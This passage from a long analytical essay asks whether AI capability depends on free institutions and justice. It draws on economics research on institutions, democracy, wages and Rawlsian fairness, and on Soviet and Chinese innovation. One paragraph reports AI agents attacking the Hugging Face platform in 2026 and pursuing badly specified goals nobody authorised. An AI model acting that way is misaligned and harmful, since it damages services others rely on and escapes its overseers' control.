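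Rulers may fear losing power even more than losing income. Emperor Francis I of Austria resisted railways because he thought they might bring revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson modelled such choices in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). In their model, rulers who face strong competition risk losing power if they block a useful technology, and rulers who are completely secure have no reason to block it. Rulers between these extremes, whose entrenched power an invention might upset, do block. A foreign threat makes them less likely to do so, because a backward country may lose a war.

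On this theory, rivalry between the United States and China makes it less likely that either will block AI outright. An autocrat would instead fund systems that watch people and restrict those that help people organise. China's support for facial recognition fits this pattern. In a democracy, the danger would come from large firms and licensed professions that want rules to keep newcomers out. The industry's short history suggests that newcomers matter. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI, founded two years earlier, was the first to turn it into a mass product. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

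Talent can also go to waste when permits, loans and contracts go to the ruler's friends, because an able graduate may earn more by winning the ruler's favour than by inventing. AI companies in such a country would promote people for their connections, and their best researchers would emigrate. But a frontier laboratory needs only a few thousand researchers, and even a corrupt state can pay and protect that many, as the Soviet Union did with its physicists. Favour-seeking seems more likely to hold back the thousands of ordinary firms that might use AI. In free countries too, a laboratory gains more from hiring lobbyists the more it depends on export licences and defence contracts.

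The last mechanism is censorship. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that science advances by criticism and so needs a society that permits it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), argues that early modern Europe benefited from being divided, because no ruler could suppress an idea everywhere and a thinker in trouble could move to a rival state and keep corresponding with colleagues across the continent. Even so, Descartes, who lived in the relatively tolerant Dutch Republic, withheld his book on physics after the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633. *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, by Yoon, Kim and Boudreaux, proposes press freedom and economic freedom as the two links between democracy and innovation.

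Computers can check much of the work in AI research, so censorship that leaves mathematics and engineering alone may do little harm to models' test scores. It would probably do more damage where progress depends on someone reporting bad news, such as a model's dangerous behaviour or the failure of a minister's favourite project.

If invention depends on open criticism, commercial secrecy should also hinder laboratories in free countries, because it hides their methods from outside critics much as a censor would. The leading American laboratories publish far less about how they build their models than they did in 2019, yet capability has kept rising quickly. Criticism among colleagues in a large laboratory may be enough, or work that a computer can check may need less open debate than the natural philosophy of Descartes's time did.

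### The evidence from former colonies

If these mechanisms are strong, countries with better institutions should be richer. They are, but that could be because rich countries can afford better institutions. To separate cause from effect, economists look for an "instrument", something that changed institutions in the past and could have affected today's incomes only through that change.

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used the death rates of Europeans in the colonies to estimate how institutions affect modern incomes. Where Europeans could survive, as in New Zealand, they settled in large numbers and demanded secure property and limits on government. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, colonial powers were more likely to set up states designed to extract wealth. The Belgian Congo was an extreme case. The study assumes that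 these institutions outlasted independence and that the old death rates affect modern incomes only through them.

The study covered 64 former colonies. It measured institutions with a commercial rating, from 0 to 10, of how safe private investment was from government seizure between 1985 and 1995. Settler mortality alone accounted for 27 percent of the variation in this rating. Each extra point raised the logarithm of income per person by 0.94 (standard error 0.16), which multiplied income by about 2.6. Without the African countries, the effect was smaller, at 0.58, which multiplied income by about 1.8. Giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could make it up to seven times richer in the long run. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2000) attributed about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

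Albouy (2012), in a comment published under the same title, attacked the mortality data. Only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates from within their own borders. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson assigned the other 36 rates from places they thought had similar diseases. For example, they used rates from French campaigns in western Mali for countries as far away as Angola and Uganda. Mali's own rate was 2,940 deaths a year per thousand soldiers, because an epidemic had killed 49 percent of a force in two months and they multiplied that by six to get an annual rate. For 16 Latin American countries, they based the rates on a few deaths among bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match the rates for French soldiers in Mexico.

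Some figures also came from soldiers in barracks and others from soldiers on campaign, who died of disease much more often. The study used campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor and badly governed, which favoured its hypothesis. When Albouy dropped the borrowed rates and controlled for these differences, the link between mortality and institutions virtually disappeared.

The three economists had already answered a draft of this comment in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011). They agreed that the highest mortality rates were a problem and capped them at 250 per thousand, which a leading authority of the 1840s considered the maximum for the unhealthiest places. With the cap, their result held even in the 28 countries whose data Albouy accepted. They also objected that he had dropped almost 60 percent of the sample, and that colonial soldiers did much the same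 things on campaign as at other times.

The cap is sensible, since a rate of three deaths per settler per year can't describe the risk any would-be settler expected. But 28 countries are too few for a precise estimate, and the reply itself shows that the uncapped results depend significantly on how one of them, Gambia, is scored. The data are better evidence that institutions affect income than they are for any particular size of that effect.

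*Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), by Edward Glaeser and three co-authors, raises an objection that better mortality data would not answer. Settlers brought their schooling and skills as well as their laws, so low mortality could have made a colony rich through its people's knowledge. The paper also objects that ratings of expropriation risk measure what governments do, not what stops them from doing otherwise. A dictator who chooses to leave investors alone can score as well as a president whom the courts would restrain. Glaeser and his co-authors think that many poor countries escape poverty by accumulating human and physical capital, often under dictators with good policies, and improve their political institutions afterwards. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson cite the two Koreas as evidence that institutions matter. Glaeser and his co-authors see South Korea as evidence that growth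 comes before better political institutions, because it grew fast under military rule and became a democracy only in the late 1980s.

### The evidence from new democracies

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) avoided much of this problem by following the same countries over time. It covered 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it. Countries tend to democratise after a slump, so simply comparing income before and after would confuse the recovery with the effect of democracy. The study therefore compared countries that democratised with others whose incomes had recently followed a similar path. Twenty-five years later, the new democracies were about 20 percent richer than they would otherwise have been, which is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

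Democratisation might still have coincided with something else that was good for growth. Because democratisation spreads in regional waves, Acemoglu and colleagues checked for this by looking only at the part of each country's change that its neighbours' changes could predict. They found an effect of about 25 percent. This is close to the earlier estimate, which makes the result more convincing, though a regional wave could also bring economic changes that the controls miss.

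The study also bears on Glaeser's objection. In its main estimates, secondary school enrolment was about a fifth higher 25 years after democratisation, and child mortality was about a fifth lower. Human capital may therefore be partly a product of democracy rather than a rival explanation for growth. But democracy raised growth more in countries where more people already had secondary schooling, so Glaeser and his co-authors could be correct that education matters in its own right.

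### From growth to the frontier

A country can grow fast without inventing anything, by building schools and buying machines that foreigners designed. Economists usually look for technological progress in national accounts by measuring total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. The 2019 study by Acemoglu and colleagues found no evidence that democracy affects total factor productivity, although Democracy Digest's *Democracy fosters economic growth (but democratization is no walk in the park)* reported that it had found "vast gains in productivity". Depending on the method, the study's estimates for 25 years after democratisation ranged from a fall of about 12 percent to a rise of about 7 percent, and none differed significantly from zero. Democracy seemed to raise growth through investment, schooling, health and economic reform.

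That makes it harder to use the study to show that freedom produces inventions. It doesn't refute the claim, because most countries that democratised in those years were far from the frontier, and productivity in such countries depends mainly on adopting existing technology.

Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi (2007) came closer to the question in *Democracy, Technology, and Growth* by comparing sectors. They found that political rights helped growth in sectors near the technological frontier, but made no difference or did harm in sectors far behind it. They argue that accountable governments protect vested interests less, so democracies have lower barriers to new firms, and that new firms matter most where there is nobody left to copy. The opposite effects in different sectors might also explain why earlier evidence for whole economies was, as they note, weak.

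The political scientists Rui Tang and Shiping Tang argue that democracy's most important advantage over autocracy in promoting growth is that liberty leads to innovation. The economist Tyler Cowen agrees in Marginal Revolution's *Is innovation democracy's unique advantage?* (2018), but doesn't think the claim is easy to prove.

The studies conflict on whether freedom matters most at the frontier. If it does, democratisation should help rich countries more than poor ones, but Acemoglu and colleagues found no significant difference by income. However, few countries near the frontier changed regime between 1960 and 2010, so their data could easily miss a difference. For frontier technology, the claim about entry is the best-supported part of the argument, though the evidence for it concerns productivity growth in advanced industries rather than major inventions.

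### From a minimum to an improvement

Even if frontier invention needs free institutions, the leading countries' institutions may already be good enough. Once the risk of expropriation is low, reducing it further helps investors little. If a government has a 10 percent chance of seizing a factory each year, the owner has a 35 percent chance of keeping it for ten years. Cutting the yearly risk to 1 percent raises that to 90 percent. Cutting it by the same proportion again, to 0.1 percent, raises it only to 99 percent.

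England's history fits this pattern. The political settlement that North and Weingast describe was in place by about 1701. Watt's steam engine and the great inventions in cotton spinning came more than sixty years later, under a Parliament that did not reform its electoral system until 1832. If invention required continual political improvement, England should have produced few major inventions in this period, though a very long delay between political improvement and invention could also explain the timing.

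The cross-country studies can't show that improvement is necessary either. In the settler-mortality study, the United States already had the maximum score of 10 for protection against expropriation. The 2019 study classified each country as either a democracy or not, and counted both Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan as democracies in 2010. It therefore measures the effect of becoming a democracy, not what an established democracy would gain by governing itself better.

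Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, used data from around the world to test whether political change affects innovation. Democracies innovated more than autocracies, but the evidence did not support Popper's view that democracy causes innovation, whichever of several measures of innovation they used. Democracies may innovate more because they are richer, or the effects of freedom may take too long to appear in such data. In either case, political reforms passed now would be unlikely to do much for AI capability in the next few years.

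Creative destruction is a better reason to think that institutions must improve. Every successful newcomer becomes an established firm with the money to keep out the next one. If AI companies grow much richer and more powerful than earlier firms, the competition law and lobbying rules that allowed OpenAI to enter in 2015 may be too weak to protect later newcomers. Governments would then need stronger institutions just to keep entry as open as it was. This argument assumes that further progress depends on newcomers, but a laboratory whose own AI does most of its research might keep advancing without them.

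## The case that institutions decide what capability does and for whom

If a laboratory trained a model that read medical scans better than any radiologist, hospitals would still have to buy it, regulators would have to approve it, and courts would have to settle who pays for its mistakes. These institutions, along with tax authorities and trade unions, would also affect whether the savings went to patients, staff, hospital owners or the company that made the model. Writers who stress the role of institutions can accept that capability grows without progress in justice or institutions, but they deny that we can predict much about how life will change from that growth alone.

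### From a model to its use

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. They think it may transform society, but they expect that to take decades and expect people to remain in control.

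*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes invention, innovation and adoption. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and is the stage that raises capability. Innovation turns those methods into products, which people and firms then decide to use in the adoption stage. Narayanan illustrates the sequence with programming in slides of the same title. The language model is the method, an AI code editor is the product, and early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. In a last stage, adaptation, habits change more deeply, and people might come to expect software tailored to each user.

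Different things limit how fast each stage can go. A company has to build a reliable product, its customers have to reorganise their work, and both have to comply with the law. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, buying more chips from Nvidia does not speed this up. Suppose a better model takes a year to train, a company needs three more years to turn it into a hospital product, and hospitals take another ten to buy it and reorganise around it. If AI then does so much of the research that the next model takes a month, patients benefit after about 13 years instead of 14.

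Acemoglu draws a similar lesson from speech recognition in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that Huxiu published in Chinese as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95 percent accurate in 1997, but consumers gained almost nothing from the technology for the next twenty years. Acemoglu blames corporate takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. None of these obstacles was a law, and it isn't clear that better government would have removed them.

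The argument therefore shows that organisations and rules affect the pace of adoption, but not that better institutions would speed it up. A regulator that requires a clinical trial before hospitals can use a model will slow the model's adoption, and may be right to do so.

AI might also shorten the later stages. A model that writes software could build the hospital product in weeks rather than years. A new firm that uses AI from the start has no old habits to change, and it could take customers from firms that have them. In an April 2026 paper on the jobs debate, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, contrasts "the patient", including Narayanan, Kapoor and Acemoglu, with "the alarmed", who fear that competition from such firms could speed up layoffs. How easily a new firm can enter depends on the industry. Anyone can start a web design business, but a bank or a hospital needs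 a licence, so rules would slow AI's spread more in some industries than in others.

### How the thesis has changed since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn their thesis, but they have clarified it and stated more openly what could overturn it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that readers who came to agree with them out of disappointment with GPT-5 might not have understood the thesis. It is mainly about how slowly society absorbs AI, so the strength or weakness of a single model is little evidence for or against it.

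Narayanan and Kapoor have also accepted evidence of rising capability. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan (2026), objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Google had also not checked whether the agents copied existing systems. They still counted the experiment as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

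In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed that AI's effects on jobs had so far been slow, but thought its risks abnormal because even developers don't know what dangerous abilities a new model will have. The reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), separates the forecast about jobs from the view of misuse. The forecast rests on slow adoption, but the view of misuse can't, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to reorganise. It depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society can withstand and recover from harm.

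On safety, the normal-technology view comes close to saying that institutions must improve. The original essay holds that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. The 2026 reply still opposes such interventions and prefers "resilience", such as helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their own software. But resilience needs a government that can pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate its agencies, and the reply concedes that decades of added veto points and procedure have made it hard for the American state to act. So a person can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that capability will change the economy slowly under present institutions, and still conclude from their argument that those institutions are not good enough for safety.

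In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The original essay had rejected scenarios of sudden take-off. Narayanan now said people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He was still presenting the framework in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

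The condition makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative about the next few years. The doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic is not a discontinuity, and it happened at the stage where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is deliberately weakest. Someone who expects the acceleration to continue could accept their account of electricity and still doubt that it applies to AI. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks their essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it isn't evidence about how fast hospitals or banks adopt AI. A better test of the thesis is whether organisations adopt a much more capable model faster than they adopted its predecessors.

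### AI compared with markets and bureaucracies

Narayanan and Kapoor treat institutions mostly as something AI has to pass through. *AI as Social Technology*, another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI itself as the same kind of thing as an institution. It builds on work by the political scientist Henry Farrell with Alison Gopnik, James Evans and others, and defines a social technology as a systematic means of reorganising relationships among people. Markets, bureaucracies and democracy are older examples.

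The comparison depends on an idea from Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and the study of administration. People build institutions to simplify a world too complex for their limited minds to grasp. A baker who sees the price of flour rise buys less without having to know that a harvest failed. A ministry that can't know every family relies on a census. The essay calls these simplified pictures "coarse-grainings". A language model also simplifies the world, by compressing an enormous amount of writing into a statistical summary that people can question in ordinary language.

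The essay argues that the Industrial Revolution depended on new ways of organising people, including large bureaucracies, wide markets and mass schooling, as well as new machines. It says that scholars who compare AI with steam or electricity have paid less attention to these organisational changes. A power loom would not have changed much in a country with no wholesale trade, wage labour or way to keep accounts.

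It is harder to say whether the technology or the institutions came first. According to the historian Alfred Chandler, an American railway, the Western Railroad, drew up clear lines of authority only after two of its trains collided in 1841. In that case, the technology came first and made the institution necessary. If AI follows this pattern, capability could grow for years before the institutions that make good use of it exist. The essay's history supports the claim that large effects need new institutions, but it doesn't show that the institutions have to be ready in advance.

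Simplification also affects power, because somebody chooses what to leave out. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare cases. Suppose a welfare office uses a model that decides 99 percent of ordinary claims correctly but only 70 percent of claims from a minority who make up 1 percent of claimants. Its overall accuracy is 98.7 percent, but a member of that minority has a 30 percent chance of a wrong decision. A better model might make such errors rarer, but whether she can get one corrected depends on whether the office hears appeals, which tests of the model don't measure.

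The comparison also complicates the distinction between level and change. If AI becomes part of how a welfare office or a market works, that office or market changes as AI spreads, even if no one passes a reform. Institutions that look constant in an index of governance may be working quite differently, and possibly worse.

### Why doubled output need not raise wages

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make the argument about who gains. They dispute what they call the "productivity bandwagon", which Acemoglu described in geopolitique.eu's *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024) as the idea that technological advances automatically bring shared prosperity. He compares it to a folk theorem, so widely accepted that it had no name until he and Johnson gave it one.

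The belief seems reasonable because a firm whose workers produce more can afford to pay them more, but it doesn't have to. An employer deciding whether to hire another person considers how much that person would add to output, which economists call the marginal product of labour. Average productivity, which is total output divided by the number of workers, can rise while the marginal product stays the same. For example, in an automated factory that needs only one worker, output per worker would be enormous, but a second worker would add nothing.

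A less extreme example is a factory that has 100 workers, makes 1,000 chairs a day, and earns $20 on each chair after paying for materials. One more worker would add 6 chairs a day, fewer than the average of 10, because some of the output comes from existing machinery. The extra worker is therefore worth $120 a day, and competition among employers sets the wage at that amount. The owner can now double output either with better tools that make every worker twice as productive, or with robots that make another 1,000 chairs a day by themselves while the workers carry on as before.

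| | Before | Better tools | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs made per day | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chairs per worker | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Chairs that one more worker adds | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| What that worker is worth per day | $120 | $240 | $120 |
| Workers' share of earnings at that wage | 60% | 60% | 30% |

Output per worker doubles in both cases. With better tools, the owner would hire more people at $120, and so would every rival with the same tools, so they bid wages up towards $240. With robots, no employer has a reason to pay more than $120. After wages, the owner's daily earnings rise from $8,000 to $28,000, less the cost of the robots. If robots also took over the tasks an extra worker would have done, the marginal product could fall below 6 chairs, and then wages would fall or people would lose their jobs.

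The general relation is:

wage = b × p × α × (output per worker)

Here p is what the firm earns on each unit and α is the elasticity of output with respect to labour, so α times output per worker is the marginal product. The factor b is bargaining power, which equals 1 when employers compete freely for workers. Believers in the bandwagon in effect assume that b, p and α stay constant, so that wages rise with output per worker. The robots double output per worker but cut α from 0.6 to 0.3, so the wage stays the same.

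Bargaining power can matter as much as the machines. If the factory is the only employer in town, its workers may get the better tools and still earn $120 because they have nowhere else to work, so b falls from 1 to 0.5. A strong union, however, could win a share of the gains from the robots. If the robots cost $5,000 a day to run, the owner is $15,000 a day better off, and winning a third of that would add $50 to each worker's daily pay. Labour law and competition law therefore help set wages even when they don't affect the technology.

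Even if better tools don't directly raise wages at the factory, ordinary people could gain in two ways. First, competition might lower the price of chairs. If output doubled and the factory's earnings on each chair fell to $10, an extra worker would still be worth only $120 a day to the factory, but everyone who bought chairs would gain, including the workers. Second, demand for workers might rise elsewhere. If households spend what they save on chairs on restaurant meals, or the owner spends the profits on a new house, cooks and builders will be in greater demand, and the factory may have to pay more to keep its staff. The arithmetic shows that wages can stay flat while productivity doubles, but not that they usually do.

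### Who chooses the direction

Acemoglu thinks society can influence whether inventors build something more like the tools or more like the robots. In Me, Myself, and AI's *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), he argues for technology that creates new tasks for people and complements their skills. His examples are fairly modest. Acemoglu (2023) told a US Senate committee that AI could help an electrician diagnose a rare fault by showing what others had learned from similar cases. The 2026 essay that Huxiu carried suggests a tool that predicts which pupils will struggle with a lesson, so their teacher can help them.

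In the same essay he blames the industry's preference for automation partly on the business models of large technology companies and on a market that is hard for newcomers to enter, and partly on a fixation with superhuman machines. He proposes that governments:

- tax labour and capital at the same rate
- subsidise demonstration projects
- tax digital advertising
- create markets where experts can sell high-quality data

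Tax policy matters because a firm that pays less tax on a machine than on a worker may automate a job that the worker could do more cheaply.

The essay also predicts that AI will be able to fully take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years, and says that AI's successes in programming and radiology are confined to laboratory settings. The claim about programming is out of date, since AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026. But the argument about wages doesn't depend on the forecast. If automation comes faster than Acemoglu expects, whether α falls will matter sooner.

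Alberto Garzón, in Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026), defends Acemoglu for raising workers' interests but calls his proposals too vague. The Economist had attacked Acemoglu from the opposite political side that August, and according to Mindel's *Extraordinary Machine* (2026), it found his work on institutions theoretically imprecise and empirically weak. Imprecision would be a serious fault, because if any wage rise counts as evidence of good institutions and any stagnation as evidence of bad ones, the claim that institutions decide who gains can't be proved wrong. The factory example avoids this problem by using measurable quantities, such as workers' share of earnings and the number of employers competing for workers.

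Acemoglu wants democratic control over the direction of technical progress. In *Democratic control of the means of prediction* (2022), Maximilian Kasy, also an economist, summarises Acemoglu's reasoning that technical progress creates winners and losers, that social decisions determine its direction, and that only democratic control can make sure those decisions benefit people broadly. Kasy agrees and extends the argument from production to automated decisions. An AI system optimises some reward using data, so Kasy wants democratic control over who defines the reward, who owns the data and who does the optimising.

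In October 2026, Acemoglu posted a series of daily questions about AI on Twitter, and the economist Joshua Gans answered them. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, collected the seven questions and replies. Acemoglu argued that if AI is even half as important as people say, its direction is a matter for democratic institutions, not for experts alone. He listed four reasons that others give for leaving it to experts:

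- Polarisation has damaged democratic decision-making.
- Most citizens don't understand AI well enough.
- Competition between laboratories, or between the United States and China, provides enough discipline.
- The industry's leaders are enlightened enough for the public to trust them.

He found much of this unpersuasive. He replied to the first point, for example, that societies can overcome polarisation and that big decisions sometimes bring them together.

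Gans agreed with part of the diagnosis. He agreed that somebody always chooses what an AI system optimises, and that people in a few laboratories are imposing their choices on everyone else, sometimes without anyone noticing. He mentioned the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a constitution for its models without a public convention.

They disagreed more sharply about the remedy. Acemoglu was worried by AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. He suspected that their training had produced "distorted intelligence", which pursues a badly specified goal in ways nobody authorised. As Gans describes it, Acemoglu wanted walls that confine AI to safe uses. Gans objected that this would stop experiments and leave discovery to a few. He argued that under such a rule most people would never have used AI and start-ups would have had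 no chance. He admitted a bias, since he has an interest in an AI teaching assistant, one of the products he thought the walls would block. He preferred to deal with harms after they appear, as people have learned to do with each other.

Gans's approach works best when harm is visible and reversible. Parents can soon tell that an AI tutor is useless and stop paying for it, but nobody can undo an epidemic. His approach also depends on good institutions to deal with harms afterwards, such as courts that award damages and regulators that recall products. Acemoglu's walls are vulnerable to lobbying, as his own work on established interests predicts. Large companies will press whoever decides which uses are safe to exclude newcomers.

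Democratic control and confinement are also separate proposals, because voters could choose open experimentation with strict liability, and a small committee of experts could impose confinement without consulting anyone.

### What justice asks of AI

The argument so far has been about what institutions do, but Iason Gabriel's essay on Rawls is about what they owe people. Rawls said almost nothing about technology, mentioning it three times in *A Theory of Justice*. Gabriel argues that Rawls should have said more, because people choose how to design and use technology, and those choices then shape the institutions Rawls cared about.

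Gabriel gives two reasons why the principles of distributive justice apply to AI in such institutions. One is what Rawls called background justice. A long series of transactions that each look acceptable can leave some people so poor that they have to take whatever terms the rich offer, so society needs rules that counteract this. AI increasingly carries out or affects those rules, and its predictions can be self-fulfilling. If a lender's system marks someone as a risk, the lender will charge that person more, which makes a default more likely. The other reason is that decisions about housing, credit or prison profoundly affect a person's life.

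A company therefore can't justify such a system by its private aims alone, and it has a duty to test it and explain it in terms non-specialists understand. Gabriel also suggests that AI's capacity for intrusion may require adding privacy to the list of basic liberties.

The most demanding requirement concerns the worst-off. Suppose the poorest group in a country has an average income of $10,000, and the government can choose among three AI systems for running its job centres. System A is the cheapest but would reduce that income to $9,500. System B would raise it to $10,500, and system C would raise it to $11,000 at greater cost to better-off taxpayers. In Gabriel's view, A fails whatever its other benefits. B improves on the present but may still be unjust, because C would have done more for the worst-off. Gabriel also thinks the government can't make up for choosing A just by paying the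 poorest, because a fairer design can prevent some inequalities, including losses of self-respect, that money can't repair.

Anyone who rejects Rawls can reject this standard. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that a distribution is just if people acquired their property justly and traded it freely. On his view, the owner who paid for the chair factory's robots would do nobody an injustice by keeping the profits. Gabriel's argument also applies most clearly to systems that people already use in major institutions, and he admits that its reach beyond these is less certain. Nobody uses a model that stays in the laboratory to decide who gets a loan, so the theory applies much less to capability by itself than to diffusion and the sharing of gains.

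### Whether an unjust gain counts as progress

Gabriel says that a technology that harms the worst-off fails a requirement of justice. One could go further and say that it isn't progress. Rawls held that people must reform or abolish unjust institutions however efficient they are, and it may seem natural to treat inventions the same way. AI then couldn't make progress without justice, which would seem to settle the dispute.

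But this settles the matter by definition. Two people who watch the robots arrive at the chair factory might agree about how many chairs it makes, what the workers earn and what the owner keeps, and both think the result unjust. One might still call it progress in making chairs, with unjust effects, while the other refuses to call it progress. Measuring the factory further wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about the word "progress" and perhaps about how much the extra chairs are worth.

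The same goes for AI. If "progress" means gains that are also just, "there is no progress in AI without justice" would remain true even if an unjust government trained a model ten times as capable as any before it, so it can't help anyone predict whether the government will succeed. The question becomes factual again if we replace "progress" with "capability" or with a particular effect on wages.

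The moral claim still matters for decisions. A parliament choosing whether to subsidise system A or system C should care who gains, and calling A "progress" might make it sound better than it is. But refusing to use the word can also hide things that matter morally. If a company uses AI to find a cure for a cancer and sells it only to the rich, the distribution may be unjust, but the patients who recover have still benefited, and because the cure exists, a later government could make it available to everyone. On Gabriel's strictest standard, which asks whether another design would have done more for the worst-off, few inventions would qualify as progress.

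A gain in capability can even be large because it is unjust. A system that let a secret police force read and understand every private message in a country would be a large gain in capability. It would greatly change the balance of power there and make most people's lives worse.

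## Whether unfree states can innovate at the frontier

If major inventions need free institutions, an autocracy would have to wait for a free country to make them and then buy or copy them. Several autocracies have worked at or near the technological frontier since the nineteenth century, though they lacked different freedoms. The Soviet Union allowed neither free elections nor private companies. Imperial Germany had private companies and independent courts, but its elected parliament could not dismiss the government. China today has large private companies but no court that can overrule the Communist Party.

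### Kornai's list

János Kornai, a Hungarian economist best known for explaining why planned economies ran short of goods, examined their record of invention in *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010). He listed 87 major civilian innovations since the Russian Revolution of 1917, with the country and company that first brought each to market, and none came from a socialist country.

Kornai concedes that his choice of innovations is arbitrary, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. If socialist countries had produced a tenth of all major civilian innovations, a random list of 87 would miss all of theirs about once in 10,000 tries. If they had produced 3 percent, it would miss them all about 7 percent of the time. The list could still be biased. For example, it omits the large-scale production of synthetic rubber, which Soviet factories began in 1932 and which arguably deserves a place.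 Most socialist countries were also poorer than the countries that dominate the list, and poor capitalist countries invented little too. But East Germany and Czechoslovakia had advanced industries before central planning, so poverty can't be the whole explanation.

Kornai also left out medicines and military products. The military omission matters more than the arbitrary choice, because Soviet planners sent many of their best engineers to work on weapons. The list is therefore a better measure of what a planned economy offered its customers than of what its engineers could do.

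Socialist countries were slow to copy as well. Kornai's tables on plastics and machine tools show the Soviet Union following the pioneering countries by years, and sometimes by decades. Copying should have been easier than inventing, since Soviet planners could see that the product worked. But a factory manager who had to meet a monthly target lost output while refitting the plant, and gained little if the new product succeeded.

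Whether Rubik's cube counts as a socialist innovation depends on how we define innovation. Ernő Rubik, a teacher of design in Budapest, invented it in 1974, and Hungarian toy shops were selling it by 1977. By a strict reading of "first brought to market", that makes it a socialist innovation, but Kornai lists it under Ideal Toy, the American company that sold it to the world from 1980. Similarly, the Czech chemist Otto Wichterle developed soft contact lenses under socialism, and an American company turned them into a mass product. In both cases the invention came from an unfree country and a free one did most of the selling, so Kornai's list is better evidence about diffusion than about capability.

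He thinks capitalism innovates because anyone may try an idea without permission, success can make people enormously rich, firms compete, there is room for many experiments to fail, and investors have money to spare for risky projects. These conditions have little to do with elections or free speech, and a dictatorship could allow all five.

### Rockets and dyes

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In 1961 it put the first person in space. These were large gains, since the missile changed the balance of power. The engineers seem to have lacked secure rights. Sergei Korolev, who led the rocket's design, had been arrested in 1938 and held prisoner for about six years.

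The rocket programme behind Sputnik dates from 1946, when Stalin was still in power, so the milder rule that followed his death in 1953 doesn't fully explain the launch. A stronger objection is that the programme began by copying. Soviet engineers learned from captured German V-2 missiles and from German specialists taken to the Soviet Union. But they then went well beyond the V-2, so copying is a weaker explanation for their later lead.

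Rocketry suited a command economy. The state was the only customer, it knew what it wanted, and a launch showed whether the design worked. Soviet computing had some of the same advantages but needed a large civilian industry to supply parts, write software and find new uses. In the late 1960s the government decided to base its main family of computers on IBM's designs. Genetics fared worse because an autocrat can ruin a science as well as favour one, and the scientists have no way to appeal. Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected the existence of genes, and in 1948 the authorities in effect banned genetics.

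Imperial Germany led the world in chemicals, a civilian industry. By 1914 its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and in 1913 the chemical company BASF opened the first plant to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, using a reaction that Fritz Haber had demonstrated a few years earlier. Fertiliser made this way now helps to feed billions of people. The emperor appointed the chancellor, whom parliament could not remove, but the country had a patent law, courts that enforced it, and some of the best universities in the world. The German case therefore refutes the claim that frontier invention needs democracy, but is consistent with the claim that it needs secure property and free inquiry.

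Soviet rocketry is harder to reconcile with even that claim, but it is evidence only about a field that the state chose and paid for. We can't tell from either case whether an autocracy's political aims helped its inventors or merely did not stop them.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest, and whether the government's purchases for that purpose help companies innovate. If both are true, autocracy and AI strengthen each other.

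The study combined three sets of records. It drew reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 from a news database. The finance ministry's archive of almost three million government contracts identified the agencies that had bought from any of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. One typical contract, with a police department in the northern province of Heilongjiang, called for a system that covered at least 30 million people. The study measured innovation by the software that companies must register with another ministry. As a check, it compared this register with the stock-market prospectus of Megvii, a leading company, and found all 103 of Megvii's releases.

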